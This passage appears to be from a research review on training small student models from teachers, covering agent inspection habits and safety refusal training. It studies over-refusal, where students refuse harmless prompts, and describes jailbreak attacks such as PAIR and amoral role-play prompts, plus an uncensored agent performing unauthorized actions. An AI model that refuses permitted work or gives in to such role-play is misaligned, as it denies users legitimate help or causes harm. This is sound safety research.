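|---|---|---|---|
| High ratio | 14.3 | 7.5 | 14.6 |
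| Random | 13.5 | 7.1 | 13.8 |
| Low ratio | 11.1 | 5.6 | 11.8 |

Both students did best with the high-ratio runs and worst with the low-ratio ones. Still, the ratio predicts less well when we include the earlier comparison of shortest and longest runs, which used the same pool of hard tasks. The longest runs had a higher ratio (14.8%) than the high-ratio set, but the 32B student trained on them scored only 12.7%. The ratio seems useful but too imprecise to rank similar sets of runs.

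The most practical evidence comes from changing the teacher's instructions. The researchers told Claude to inspect the environment and the relevant files thoroughly, and to write or change things only after verifying what was there. Claude's ratio on the same 8,100 tasks rose from 2.5% to 6.6%, and the 32B student's score rose from about 15.5% to 19.5%, level with GLM-5's student. Claude's own success rate on the full set of about 15,000 tasks also rose from 88.7% to 95.4%.

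This experiment avoids many of the problems of comparing different models because the teacher and the tasks stayed the same. It doesn't completely isolate the effect of the checks, since the new instruction probably also made the runs longer and may have changed the explanations. But two extra sentences of instruction can improve a strong teacher that works too tersely, and a developer can use them without knowing which of these changes mattered.

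### Difficult examples and failed runs

DeepSeek's runs were also the hardest to imitate. At the end of training, the 32B student's loss was 0.183 on DeepSeek's runs and between 0.063 and 0.070 on the other three teachers'. The researchers attribute this to the habit of inspection, which differs from how Qwen3 normally works. Some of the gap could also come from wording that Qwen3 rarely uses. A developer who chose the teacher whose runs gave the lowest loss would have passed over the best teacher. In mathematics, too, students learned little from very familiar traces, but they also learned poorly from very surprising ones.

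Student size clearly mattered only when the students learned from failed runs. The researchers trained both students on 2,500 runs in which DeepSeek had not solved the task. The 32B student reached 16.1%, about the same as after training on 8,100 of Claude's successes, while the 8B student reached only 3.5%, barely above its score before training. Training on 1,100 randomly chosen successes on hard tasks brought the 32B student to 13.8% and the 8B student to 7.1%. The larger number of failed runs apparently made up for their lower quality in the 32B student but not in the 8B student. The researchers suggest that a capable enough student can learn the procedure even when the result is wrong.

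Even so, keeping failed runs can make the student worse. *CLI-Universe* (2026) reports that Qwen3-32B scored 33.4% on the same benchmark after training on 6,000 successful runs, but 28.2% after training on a full set of 10,000 that included failures. In *SWE-OPD* (2026), a 9B student got worse on all three of its programming benchmarks, by 1.4 to 3.1 points, after training on a teacher's unfiltered runs, some of which had failed or stopped before the end. *SWE-OPD* suggests that filtering would probably have recovered part of the loss.

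### A student with its teacher's habits

If students learn to inspect from their teachers, their behaviour should come to resemble the teacher's. Oderinwale (2026), in *Agent trajectories as programs*, examined this in SWE-agent-LM-32B, a programming agent trained on the runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The comparison uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two agents' mixes of actions, *p* and *q*:

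$$\text{JSD}(p,q) = H\!\left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right) - \frac{1}{2}H(p) - \frac{1}{2}H(q)$$

Here *H* is entropy, a measure of how varied a mix of actions is. The divergence is 0 if both agents use each action in the same proportion, and 1 if they have no actions in common. For example, if one agent splits its commands evenly between reading and editing, and another reads 90% of the time and edits 10%, the divergence is about 0.15.

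The student and its teacher had a divergence of 0.25. Models from the same family but different generations averaged 0.52, and the same model in two harnesses 0.53. The student had picked up all of the teacher's kinds of action and shared its most distinctive habit, running a test straight after creating a file.

However, the student's successful runs resembled the teacher's only slightly more than its failed runs did, sharing 0.204 of the teacher's patterns of tool use compared with 0.193. Oderinwale suggests that closer imitation could raise the success rate, but a difference of 0.011 is very weak evidence for that. The student seems to have followed roughly the same procedure whether or not it was making progress.

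This doesn't contradict the results for terminal agents, which come from comparing students of different teachers. All of SWE-agent-LM's runs come from one student that had already learned its teacher's habits, so whether a particular run succeeds may depend on how hard the task is or whether the student understands the file it has opened. A measure based on kinds of action can't detect that understanding, because an agent can read a file exactly as its teacher would and still miss the line that matters.

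*WorkFactory* (2026) offers more evidence that habits transfer. It trained one copy of a 35B model on runs by GLM-5.3 and another on runs by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, using the same 30,000 tasks. GLM-5.3 took more turns and called more tools than DeepSeek, and the same difference appeared between their students on 220 new office tasks. Both students did much better than the untrained model.

### Other comparisons of teachers

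Raoof and colleagues found a similar mismatch between how well a model performs and how well it teaches. They trained Qwen3-8B on 10,000 trajectories from each of five teachers and tested it on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an easier set of tasks in the same style, and a 100-task sample of SWE-bench Verified.

| Teacher | SWE-bench Verified sample (%) | Easier terminal tasks (%) | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
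| GLM 4.7 | 28.0 | 17.9 | 8.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 33.3 | 14.2 | 8.2 |
| GLM 5 | 33.0 | 14.3 | 7.5 |
| GLM 4.6 | 26.0 | 17.0 | 6.4 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 21.7 | 10.4 | 3.8 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex was the strongest of these models on the benchmarks but the weakest teacher on all three. The best teacher is less certain, because GLM 4.7 comes first when each benchmark gets equal weight after adjusting for its spread, but Kimi K2.5 has the higher plain average.

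Closed models were the worst teachers in both this comparison and the one by Yang, Tao and colleagues. That may be a coincidence, but some of a closed model's reasoning can be hidden from both the harness and the student, in which case the visible part of its runs would leave out more of what made them succeed. Neither comparison tests this.

Elsewhere, a stronger teacher made little difference. *SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three teachers for a 30B programming agent, using a method that combined a small number of demonstrations with reinforcement learning. The teachers scored 38.5%, 44.6% and 51.2% on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs. Their students scored 31.7%, 31.8% and 31.1%, up from 27.7% before training. The differences between the students are well within the variation between test runs. Most of the training came from the student's own attempts,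 so the teacher's style had less influence than it would in ordinary fine-tuning. In *CLI-Universe*, a 32B student scored 2.2 points higher with Kimi-K2.6 as its teacher than with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

The pattern also appears outside agent training. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) trains models to use information from long documents. Its strongest teacher produced the weakest student, and a mid-ranked teacher produced the best.

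*TraceForge* (2026) partly supports using stronger teachers. It trained a student to write short programs, using either Qwen-Max's own traces or answers from a stronger model, Fable 5, with the reasoning rewritten in the style of the student's model family. The student trained on Qwen-Max's traces scored 18 points lower on one coding benchmark and 28 points lower on another. Using Fable 5's original reasoning instead of the rewritten version also lowered scores, by 3.7 and 7.1 points. *TraceForge* concludes that a teacher's ability is necessary but not sufficient. These tasks required single answers, with no environment to inspect, so a teacher's knowledge may matter more, and its working habits less, than in agent tasks.

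The choice of tasks can matter more than the choice of teacher. Raoof and colleagues tried 95 sources of training tasks, and the 8B student's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 ranged from 0.4% to 10.9%, which was more than it varied across their five teachers. Yang, Tao and colleagues found a similar but smaller effect. With DeepSeek as the teacher throughout, their 32B student scored 24.3% after training on 15,000 runs on their own tasks, and between 17.2% and 19.9% after training on each of three samples of the same size from another collection.

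### Visible checks in safety corrections

None of these experiments counted unsafe actions, so any conclusion about safety is an inference. A weak agent can probably learn a check that appears in the teacher's trajectory more easily than a judgement the teacher makes without showing it.

In the Harbour Foods example, a strong teacher can recognize the ".test" address as false without looking anything up and immediately warn the user. The student then has to work out for itself what was wrong. If the teacher instead opens a page in the company's software that lists address endings to reject, and then warns the user, the student can copy an action that works for any address. Opening the page also puts the relevant fact into the student's history just before the decision. The student could even handle an ending that never appeared in its training, as long as the page lists it.

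The masking experiment suggests that the student would need to train on the command that opens the page, not just read the page in the teacher's run. The experiment with Claude's instructions suggests that a developer might get such corrections from the same teacher by asking it for checks.

An agent could have a high Targeted Observation Ratio and still be unsafe. It gets full credit for wrongly deleting a customer's file if it reads the file first. A student could also learn to open the page of rejected endings and then send a warning regardless of what the page lists, especially if every corrected run ends in a warning. To prevent this, the training data would need to include runs in which the same check finds nothing wrong and the agent saves the address.

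Checks can also cause harm. Listing a folder is usually safe, but an agent that opens every document about a customer before changing one field will read private details it doesn't need. So the teacher's corrections should show the agent looking only at what it needs to decide.

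## Does a small model learn when to refuse, or only what a refusal looks like?

Refusals tend to use similar wording, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." Because that sentence fits almost any request, a student model can learn it from a few examples without learning which requests to refuse. To check for this, several studies of small models have counted both harmful responses and refusals of harmless requests. The students in these studies answer single requests in text, without using tools or taking actions, so the results are only indirect evidence about agents.

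### Scoring the trigger

A simple score combines the two counts. Let *s* be the percentage of harmful requests to which the student responds safely, and *f* the percentage of harmless requests that it refuses. Then

$$T = s - f$$

A student that refuses everything scores 100 − 100 = 0. So does a student that does whatever anyone asks, and so does one that refuses 40% of requests at random. Only a student that treats harmful and harmless requests differently can score above zero, and a perfect student scores 100. (Statisticians use the same difference, called Youden's index, to judge medical tests.)

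Averaging the error rates is less informative than reporting them separately. *THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) averages the harmful-response rates on three benchmarks with the over-refusal rate on a fourth, so lower is better. A student that refused everything would score (0 + 0 + 0 + 100) / 4 = 25. In the paper's main comparison, the best student with 0.6 billion parameters scored 29.7, which is worse than it would have scored by refusing every request.

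### Four kinds of safety training

Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3, a family of open reasoning models, in several ways. Direct refusal pairs each harmful request with a refusal and the same thought. STAR-1 uses 1,000 examples in which a larger teacher model reasons from written safety policies. SafeChain uses 40,000 responses by DeepSeek-R1. ThinkSafe, the researchers' own method, uses the same prompts as SafeChain, but the student model writes the responses.

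The table shows the smallest student's results, with the trigger score calculated from the published rates. StrongReject is a set of 313 harmful requests. The 250 harmless prompts come from XSTest and are meant to look dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process.

| Training of the 0.6B student | Harmful responses, StrongReject (%) | Harmless prompts refused, XSTest (%) | Trigger score |
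|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5 | 5.2 | 28 |
| Direct refusal | 11.8 | 83.6 | 5 |
| SafeChain | 72.8 | 0.0 | 27 |
| STAR-1 | 38.0 | 22.4 | 40 |
| ThinkSafe | 33.9 | 6.4 | 60 |

Direct refusal leads to the fewest harmful responses, but the student also refuses most harmless prompts, and it distinguishes harmful from harmless requests less well than it did before training. It seems to react mainly to alarming words. It refused 83.6% of harmless prompts that sound alarming, but responded safely to only 63.7% of the prompts in WildJailbreak, a set of harmful requests in disguise.

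The larger Qwen3 models began with much higher scores.

| Training | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 63 | 91 | 95 |
| Direct refusal | 5 | 33 | 65 | 60 |
| SafeChain | 27 | 41 | 57 | 60 |
| STAR-1 | 40 | 82 | 87 | 92 |
| ThinkSafe | 60 | 88 | 97 | 98 |

STAR-1 helped the two smaller students a good deal, but the 4B and 8B students scored 3 points lower after training on it, a difference that could be due to chance. As in mathematics, a developer who didn't measure the baseline could easily train a student that had little to gain.

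SafeChain did much more harm, raising the 4B student's rate of harmful responses to StrongReject requests from 8.3% to 41.2%. Models from 1.7B to 32B, including some that DeepSeek had already trained on R1's output, started between 3% and 64% and all ended between 39% and 58%. One explanation is that training moved each student towards R1's own rate of harmful responses, which improved the least safe students but made the safer ones worse.

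### Over-refusal in small students

After training on STAR-1, larger Qwen3 students refused fewer harmless prompts, with the rate falling from 22.4% at 0.6B to 10.8% at 1.7B and 6.8% at both 4B and 8B. We would expect this if small students learn how to refuse more readily than when to refuse. But even the larger students often refused harmless prompts after direct refusal training. The rate fell from 83.6% at 0.6B to 32.0% at 4B, but was between 35% and 40% at 8B, 14B and 32B. Every example in that training contained the same thought, so nothing in the reasoning connected the refusal to the request.

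The models that had already learned from R1 show the opposite trend. After training on STAR-1, their over-refusal rates were 1.2% at 1.5B, 2.4% at 7B and 12.0% at 8B. But the 1.5B model still gave harmful responses to 77% of StrongReject requests, so it rarely over-refused because it had hardly learned to refuse, not because it was more discerning.

The 8B model in this group is also an exception to ThinkSafe's lead, with a trigger score of 84 with STAR-1 and 72 with ThinkSafe. So a student can learn the trigger better from a teacher's reasoning than from its own.

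### What the rankings depend on

The trigger score combines rates from different sets of prompts, so it depends on which harmful requests we choose. If we replace StrongReject with HarmBench, another common set, the 0.6B student scores 26 before training, 21 after STAR-1, 41 after SafeChain and 53 after ThinkSafe. STAR-1 no longer raises the score, while SafeChain now does. Direct refusal drops to −27. Only ThinkSafe's first place and direct refusal's last place stay the same.

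A better test would pair each harmless prompt with a harmful one in similar words. XSTest includes 200 harmful prompts for this purpose, but Lee and colleagues used only the harmless prompts.

The score also counts any safe response as a success. If a weak student misunderstands a harmful request and writes nonsense, the judge model, Llama-Guard-3, will probably label the response safe. Llama-Guard-3 also filtered ThinkSafe's training data, which could have biased the results in ThinkSafe's favour. Any bias seems to have been small, because the 0.6B student still scored 57 when a different model filtered the data.

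The training settings are a bigger concern. Lee and colleagues used batches of 8, so five passes over STAR-1's 1,000 examples gave 625 updates, while three passes over SafeChain's 40,000 gave 15,000. They also trained every student with low-rank adaptation rather than updating all the weights. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Loye and colleagues, 2025) tested the published STAR-1 version of the same 7B model, which refused 34.0% of harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 2.4% for the version that Lee and colleagues trained. The same examples can evidently produce a very cautious student or a barely changed one. Among the published models, the 32B model refused fewer harmless prompts (12.4%) than the 7B model, which again favours the larger student.

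### Refusals in the student's own words

ThinkSafe is based on the idea that a student model may recognize a harmful request and still comply. The researchers put a short instruction before each harmful request, saying that the request is harmful and that the model should refuse. The student then writes its own reasoning and refusal. It answers harmless prompts directly. A guard model removes unsafe responses, and the student trains on the rest without the added instruction.

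The student therefore has to learn when to refuse from the contrast between the two kinds of prompt. The developer has already sorted them, but during training the student can tell them apart only by the request itself. An instruction could help agents in the same way. In the Harbour Foods example, a developer could tell the weak agent that an address is invalid, let it write its own warning, and remove the hint before training.

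The wording of the instruction seems to matter with a student this small. The researchers also tried asking the 0.6B student to evaluate the risks of a request, or to examine its harmful intent, before refusing, but both versions produced worse safety results than the plain instruction. They suspect the extra reasoning weakened the instruction to refuse.

#### The nearest safe target

Lee and colleagues give a mathematical reason for using the student's own responses. They measure how far one way of responding is from another by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, written KL. If *p* gives the probability of each response from the current student, and *r* the probability of each response in the training data, then

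$$\mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, p) = \sum_y r(y) \ln \frac{r(y)}{p(y)}$$

The divergence is zero when the training data match what the student already does, and large when they consist of responses the student would rarely write.

Suppose a filter accepts a fraction α of the student's responses. Let *p*⁺ be the student's distribution after the rejected responses are gone, with the remaining probabilities scaled up to total 1. The central lemma is that for any *r* made up only of accepted responses,

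$$\mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, p) = -\ln \alpha + \mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, p^{+})$$

The first term measures the change the student must make to become safe. The second is zero only if *r* equals *p*⁺, so the student's own accepted responses are the nearest safe target.

| Response to a harmful request | Student now | Student after filter | Teacher after filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | 0.80 | – | – |
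| Refuses briefly | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Refuses and suggests something safer | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.90 |

The filter accepts 20% of the student's responses, so the teacher's smallest possible distance from the student is −ln 0.2 = 1.61. The teacher gives the longer refusal more often, which adds 0.95, for a total of 2.56. Neither term depends on the teacher's size, so a small teacher can be farther from the student than a large one if its responses are less like the student's.

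But the nearest target isn't necessarily the best. The lemma measures how much of the student's existing behaviour the training data preserve, so it treats the teacher's refusals in the example as a drawback, even though they are arguably more helpful than the student's. It doesn't measure whether the student will recognize harmful requests it has never seen.

The lemma also doesn't quite describe ThinkSafe's refusals, because the added instruction changes what the student writes. If the instruction made both refusals in the example equally likely, the divergence would be 1.75, a little above the minimum. Lee and colleagues prove that ThinkSafe is closer to the student than a teacher is, on average, as long as the instruction doesn't distort the student's refusals too much. The 1.7B student's average loss per token was about 0.44 on ThinkSafe's data and 2.0 on STAR-1's, which suggests that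 its own data are close to it and that STAR-1's contained far more text to which the student gave a low probability.

#### The instruction or the author?

SafeChain trains the student on a teacher's responses. ThinkSafe has the student write its own and adds an instruction to refuse. To separate the effects of these two changes, the researchers also trained the student on answers it wrote without the instruction. The student answered each prompt five times, and they kept the prompt only if all five answers were safe, as SafeChain does with its teacher. The 8B student's combined error rate was 19.6 before training, 29.4 after SafeChain, 21.3 after training on its own uninstructed answers and 4.5 after ThinkSafe.

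Most of ThinkSafe's advantage over SafeChain therefore seems to come from the instruction, although changing which model wrote the answers also helped. The rule of five, which keeps a prompt only if all five of the student's answers are safe, explains why. A prompt the student answers safely 95% of the time has a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of being kept, while one it answers safely half the time has a 3% chance. The filter removes nearly every prompt the student could have learned from, much as a rule against improbable tokens could remove the first word of a warning.

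### Large teachers and unfamiliar teachers

Two other experiments test whether the teacher's size or its difference from the student causes the problem. Every teacher in these experiments received the refusal instruction, so the comparisons are cleaner than those with STAR-1 or SafeChain.

In the first, small students learned from larger models of the same family. Lee and colleagues report the change in reasoning scores divided by the improvement in safety. For the 0.6B Qwen3 student, this ratio was negative with every teacher, including the student itself. When trained on its own data, the student lost 1.0 point in reasoning and improved its combined error rate by 18.6, a ratio of about −0.05. A 1.5B student distilled from R1 had a ratio of about +0.44 with its own data and a smaller positive ratio with data from an 8B teacher. Larger teachers therefore brought no consistent benefit. The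 ratio is hard to interpret because a small gain in safety can make it large, and it doesn't show whether over-refusal changed.

The second experiment trained two models of similar size but different families on each other's responses. Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning score fell 22.6 points, from 64.9 to about 42, after training on responses by the 1.5B R1 student. The R1 student itself scored 53.8, so Qwen3-1.7B can't simply have fallen to the level of the model it learned from. Similar swaps between a 7B and an 8B model also lowered both models' reasoning scores.

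These losses show that a small teacher can do serious damage, but the cause may simply be formatting. The two model families mark the start of their reasoning differently, and an inconsistent format can lower a student's scores. When Lee and colleagues removed the reasoning from Qwen3-4B's refusals but left it in the other answers, the student's reasoning score fell from 77.2 to 57.8, even though the student had written all of the text itself.

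The unfamiliar teachers improved safety at least as much as the student's own text did. The 1.5B R1 student's combined error rate fell by 14.3 points with data from Qwen3-1.7B, and by only 8.0 with its own. The 7B student's rate fell by 25.3 points with data from Qwen3-8B and by 14.3 with its own. Some of these gains could come from refusing more harmless prompts, which the combined rate partly obscures. The experiment supports using the student's own text mainly to protect its other abilities. It doesn't show that a student learns the trigger better from its own text.

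In a newer study, *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a small, unfamiliar teacher improved the safety of larger students. The 1.7B teacher had learned safety during its original training. It scored each token as 3B and 8B Llama students wrote their own responses, so the students never had to imitate its text. The teacher averaged 27.4% on tests of general ability, but a student of the same size kept an average of 48.2%. The study mainly measured safety by how often harmful requests succeeded, which doesn't distinguish a model that refuses only harmful requests from one that is reluctant to answer in general.

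### Is short safety reasoning easier to learn?

If long reasoning traces are too hard for small models to learn from in mathematics, a short explanation might be better than a long one for teaching them when to refuse. In the first version of their study, Zhang and colleagues concluded that short or templated reasoning worked about as well as long reasoning and was "significantly easier for models to learn". They had trained four models of 3B to 32B parameters on 1,000 safe responses to harmful requests, mixed with 4,000 mathematics problems.

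The evidence that short reasoning is easier to learn was that long reasoning needed more training steps or a higher learning rate. The abstract of the version published in 2026 omits this claim but keeps the claim that short reasoning is about as safe. In a later test on the 7B student, the same learning rate worked best for all three kinds of reasoning. Little evidence now supports the idea that short safety reasoning needs less training.

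The "long" reasoning was also much shorter than in mathematics. In the revised data, the improved long responses averaged about 400 tokens, and the short ones about 155.

The original results look different when we include over-refusal. The next table gives trigger scores calculated from the first version's results on 50 harmful requests under three forms of attack and 250 harmless XSTest prompts.

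| Safety training data | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 36 | 17 | 42 |
| R1's ordinary reasoning | 77 | 56 | 58 | 68 |
| R1's reasoning, with safety instructions | 82 | 82 | 83 | 79 |
| Short reasoning | 71 | 84 | 82 | 79 |
| Checklist of harms | 64 | 79 | 77 | 78 |
| Fixed refusal without reasoning | 69 | 54 | 80 | 85 |

The checklist eliminated the 3B student's harmful responses, and short reasoning reduced them to 3.3%, compared with 4.7% for long reasoning with safety instructions. But the student refused 36.0% of harmless prompts after the checklist and 26.0% after short reasoning, compared with 13.6% after long reasoning. The shorter forms apparently taught the smallest student to refuse more often, but did less to teach it which prompts to refuse.

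That result comes from only one 3B model, and GPT-4o wrote the short reasoning while R1 wrote the long reasoning, so the difference in teachers could explain it. The larger students don't show this pattern. The 32B student scores best when trained on refusals with no reasoning, perhaps because it could already recognize harmful requests and only needed training to refuse them.

Visible reasoning may also affect a model's decision to refuse less than it seems to. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reports that a simple classifier, given a model's internal state before any visible reasoning, could often predict whether the model would refuse. The outcome rarely changed after the first fifth of the reasoning. So a student can write a sensible explanation that didn't produce its decision.

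#### Correct refusals with poor reasons

The comparison of R1's ordinary and instructed reasoning is easier to interpret because R1 is the teacher in both cases. PAIR, an attack that keeps rewording a request until the model complies, succeeded 77% of the time on average before training. It succeeded 50% of the time after training on R1's ordinary safe responses, but only 7% after training on responses R1 wrote when given instructions about safety.

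Both sets had passed a safety filter, but many of R1's ordinary responses reached a refusal through poor reasoning. In one example, a user asks R1 to play an amoral character and give instructions for a serious crime. R1 considers how the character would answer and how to reconcile the role with its policies, then refuses. A student trained on this response can learn to weigh the role against the rules, and it may favour the role when the prompt is slightly different. Zhang and colleagues found three common faults in the students' unsafe responses: they failed to recognise the harm, reasoned their way into answering, or decided to refuse and then answered anyway.

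The contrast resembles the experiment in which Claude became a better teacher of terminal agents after it was told to inspect files before changing them. In both cases the teacher already had the ability, and the instruction made it visible in the trace. A filter that checks only the final action of a safety correction would accept a warning even if the agent had no good reason for giving it.

#### Harmless requests that look harmful

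If all the harmless examples are about mathematics, the student can refuse everything else without increasing its loss, so it learns little about which requests to refuse. In the revised study, Zhang and colleagues added 100 harmless prompts from XSTest and tested their effect on the 7B student. Without these prompts, harmful responses were rare (1.3% to 2.0%), but over-refusal reached 54.7% in the worst case, which gives a trigger score of about 44. Adding them brought the score to about 87 after long instructed reasoning and 81 after short reasoning.

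The test probably overstates how well this remedy works, because the harmless training prompts came from the same collection as the test prompts. The published rates are consistent with a test on only the 150 remaining prompts, which would rule out exact repeats, but those prompts would still resemble the training prompts in style. Even so, 100 well-chosen examples seem to have changed what makes the student refuse more than the choice between long and short reasoning did.

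### A teacher that refuses everything

A student doesn't have to copy its teacher's over-refusal. In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) built a teacher to refuse harmful and harmless requests alike, so its trigger score would be close to zero. The teacher was a copy of the student with a "refusal direction" added to its internal activity at every token. They calculated this direction as the difference between the original model's activity on 160 harmful instructions and on 160 harmless ones.

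The student answered 100 harmful requests in its own words. At each token, the teacher supplied probabilities for what should come next, but the loss counted only 50 tokens that the researchers had linked to refusal. If *S* is that set, and *p*ₛ and *p*ₜ are the student's and teacher's probabilities, the loss at one position is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{v \in S} p_s(v) \ln \frac{p_s(v)}{p_t(v)}$$

In ordinary fine-tuning, the decision to refuse can account for only a tiny share of the loss. Here nearly all of the loss comes from that decision, and the student doesn't have to learn the rest of the teacher's wording.

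Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful responses to 19.3% of SORRY-Bench requests before training and 7.3% afterwards. Its average score on five tests of general ability barely changed, from 68.9 to 69.2. Two Llama students improved only slightly. For one of them, the average rate of harmful responses across seven benchmarks fell from 3.75% to 3.54%.

The student didn't learn to refuse everything. On AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests, Qwen2.5-7B's answers still beat those of a weak reference model 94.0% of the time, down from 96.0%. Its internal activity on such requests also stayed close to that of the original model. However, everyday requests rarely look dangerous, and neither the seven safety benchmarks nor the five tests of ability measure how often the student refuses harmless prompts that do. It could have become more cautious with those prompts without any of these scores showing it.

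One likely reason for the difference is that the student learned from the teacher only on harmful requests, most of which it could already tell from harmless ones. Training strengthened its response to requests it already recognized as harmful. Li, An and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a model that can already refuse, and Lee and colleagues make a similar assumption about ThinkSafe.

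The choice of tokens shows how easily a student can learn form alone. The first token of a refusal was mostly a word such as "Sorry" or "Unfortunately". The first seven tokens also included "illegal", "unethical" and "harmful", which are closer to a reason. In another version, the researchers chose the tokens from the unaltered model's text instead of the teacher's. For Llama-3-8B, this selected mainly line breaks. The student learned to insert empty paragraphs, and its rate of harmful responses on one benchmark rose from 1% to 75%.

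### From requests to actions

For an agent, the trigger score would compare actions. In the Harbour Foods example, *s* would be the share of invalid addresses that prompt a warning, and *f* the share of genuine addresses that do. The test cases should be pairs that differ only in the address, so that the agent can't raise its score by reacting to the form or the company's name.

AgentBoundary's matched authorized and unauthorized tasks come close to this design. If we count every authorized task that an agent failed to complete as an unnecessary refusal, Qwen3.8-27B scores 97.4 − 62.9 = 34.5 and its "uncensored" version scores 66.4 − 9.8 = 56.6. The uncensored model is better at telling the tasks apart by this measure, but it carried out about a third of the unauthorized actions. Few companies would want to deploy a model that does that, so a developer needs to see both rates as well as the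 difference between them.

Most chat models can recognize harmful requests to some extent before safety training begins, but a weak agent may not have learned that a company wants a warning about addresses ending in ".test". Methods that strengthen an existing trigger can't teach the agent that rule, so it would have to learn it from the corrected trajectories.

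## Does safe behaviour learned from demonstrations carry over to new tasks?

Slutzky and colleagues trained a small agent to copy a teacher that followed a company's safety rules, and then tested it on tasks it had not trained on. On these new tasks, it matched its teacher less often than a second agent matched a teacher with no safety rules, although the two agents had done about equally well on familiar tasks. The researchers think this is partly because the safe way to do a task changes more from one task to the next than the ordinary way does. They support this with a theorem about a simple control problem and with experiments on three kinds of agent. They did not count unsafe actions, but a few other studies did so in the agents' own runs.

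### Thirty tasks in a customer database

The agents worked in SuiteCRM, a web application for customer records. Each of the 30 tasks was a template, such as creating an account with a given name, phone number and state. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 demonstrated every task nine times with different values, both with and without seven safety rules in its instructions.

Five of the rules require the agent to warn the user immediately before entering an invalid value, such as an email address that can't be genuine, a phone number without exactly ten digits, or a due date before the start date. The other two require a warning before saving sensitive data and before creating a record with no phone number or email address. Each field that could hold an invalid value had one 40% of the time, so the demonstrations included both valid and invalid values.

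The student, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, trained on seven demonstrations of each of 24 randomly chosen tasks, 168 in total, and never saw the rules. It was given the task, the current page and up to 15 earlier actions, and learned to predict the teacher's next action, without any reasoning. The researchers tested it on the two remaining demonstrations of each training task, which used new values, and on the six tasks left out of training. They repeated the whole procedure eight times. The table gives the average error, with the standard deviation across repeats.

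| Student's teacher | Error on familiar tasks (%) | Error on new tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| With safety rules | 16.5 ± 3.5 | 25.9 ± 4.1 |
| Without safety rules | 15.8 ± 2.6 | 16.9 ± 2.1 |

New tasks cost the student of the unsafe teacher about one point and the student of the safe teacher more than nine.

### A reworded warning counts as an error

An action counted as correct only if it matched the teacher's character for character. That is a fair test for a click, which the student can write in only one way. But a good warning got no credit if it was worded differently, for example if the teacher wrote "This email address does not look real" and the student wrote "This address looks fake".

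The number of actions in the demonstrations gives an idea of how much this could matter. The safe teacher took 2,673 actions and the unsafe teacher 2,349. The 324 extra actions, 12% of the safe teacher's total, were presumably almost all warnings. Suppose that the student found the other 88% as easy to copy as the unsafe teacher's actions. Its error rate *e* on the warnings in new tasks then follows from

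$$25.94 = 0.879 \times 16.93 + 0.121\, e, \qquad e \approx 91\%$$

The same calculation for familiar tasks gives about 22%. Warnings alone could therefore account for the whole gap. The student may have failed to warn, or it may have worded the warning differently because the kind of record was new. The benchmark includes programs that check a run against the safety rules. Applying them to the student's runs would have shown which happened, but Slutzky and colleagues report only the exact matches.

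The student also never acted on its own predictions. At every step it received the history of the teacher's run, so a student that missed a warning started the next step as if it had given one. The test therefore did not cover the states that the student's own actions would have led to.

### How sharply the right action changes

The theorem deals with a system that an agent has to hold steady, such as a machine that drifts away from its set point. If *x* is the deviation, *u* the agent's action and *w* an outside disturbance, then

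$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + D w_t$$

*A* determines how much of a deviation remains after one step, *B* how strongly the action affects the deviation, and *D* how strongly the disturbance affects it. The penalty for each step is *x*ᵀ*Qx* + *u*ᵀ*Ru*, where *Q* sets the penalty for deviation and *R* the penalty for effort. Each task is a choice of *Q* and has a best controller *K*(*Q*), which multiplies the deviation to give the action.

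The ordinary controller keeps the average cost low when disturbances are random. The safe controller keeps the cost low under the worst disturbance of a limited total size, a requirement that engineers call H∞-robustness. An agent that has learned the controllers for some tasks has to estimate them for others. How far it can go wrong depends on the Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which the right controller changes as the task changes:

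$$\mathrm{Lip}(K) = \sup_{Q_1 \neq Q_2} \frac{\|K(Q_1) - K(Q_2)\|}{\|Q_1 - Q_2\|}$$

If the constant is 2, the controllers for two tasks that lie 0.1 apart differ by at most 0.2. A nearby training task is a good guide when the constant is small, but may not be when it is large.

Slutzky and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions,

$$\mathrm{Lip}(K_{\text{safe}}) \;\geq\; \frac{\alpha^3}{\|A\|\,\big(2 + 4\|B\|^2\|R^{-1}\|\big)} \cdot \mathrm{Lip}(K_{\text{unsafe}})$$

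The double bars around *A*, *B* and *R*⁻¹ denote the most that each matrix can stretch a vector. The alignment factor α lies between 0 and 1, and it is 1 if deviations last longest, actions work best and effort is penalised least in the same direction.

In a system with one dimension, every quantity is a plain number and α is 1. If *B* and *R* are also 1, the fraction becomes 1/(6*A*). At *A* = 0.1 it is 1.67, so the safe controller must change at least 1.67 times as sharply as the ordinary one. At *A* = 0.2 it is only 0.83, so the safe controller could be the smoother of the two. The theorem applies here for *A* up to about 0.26, but the fraction exceeds 1 only when *A* is below 0.167.

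The one-dimensional case can be solved exactly. With *D* also equal to 1, the safe controller multiplies the deviation by *Q*/(1 − *A*) until that factor reaches *A*, and by *A* from then on. The table compares the sizes of the two corrections for *A* = 0.1.

| Price of deviation, *Q* | Safe correction | Ordinary correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.033 | 0.003 |
| 0.09 | 0.100 | 0.008 |
| 0.50 | 0.100 | 0.033 |
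| 1.00 | 0.100 | 0.050 |

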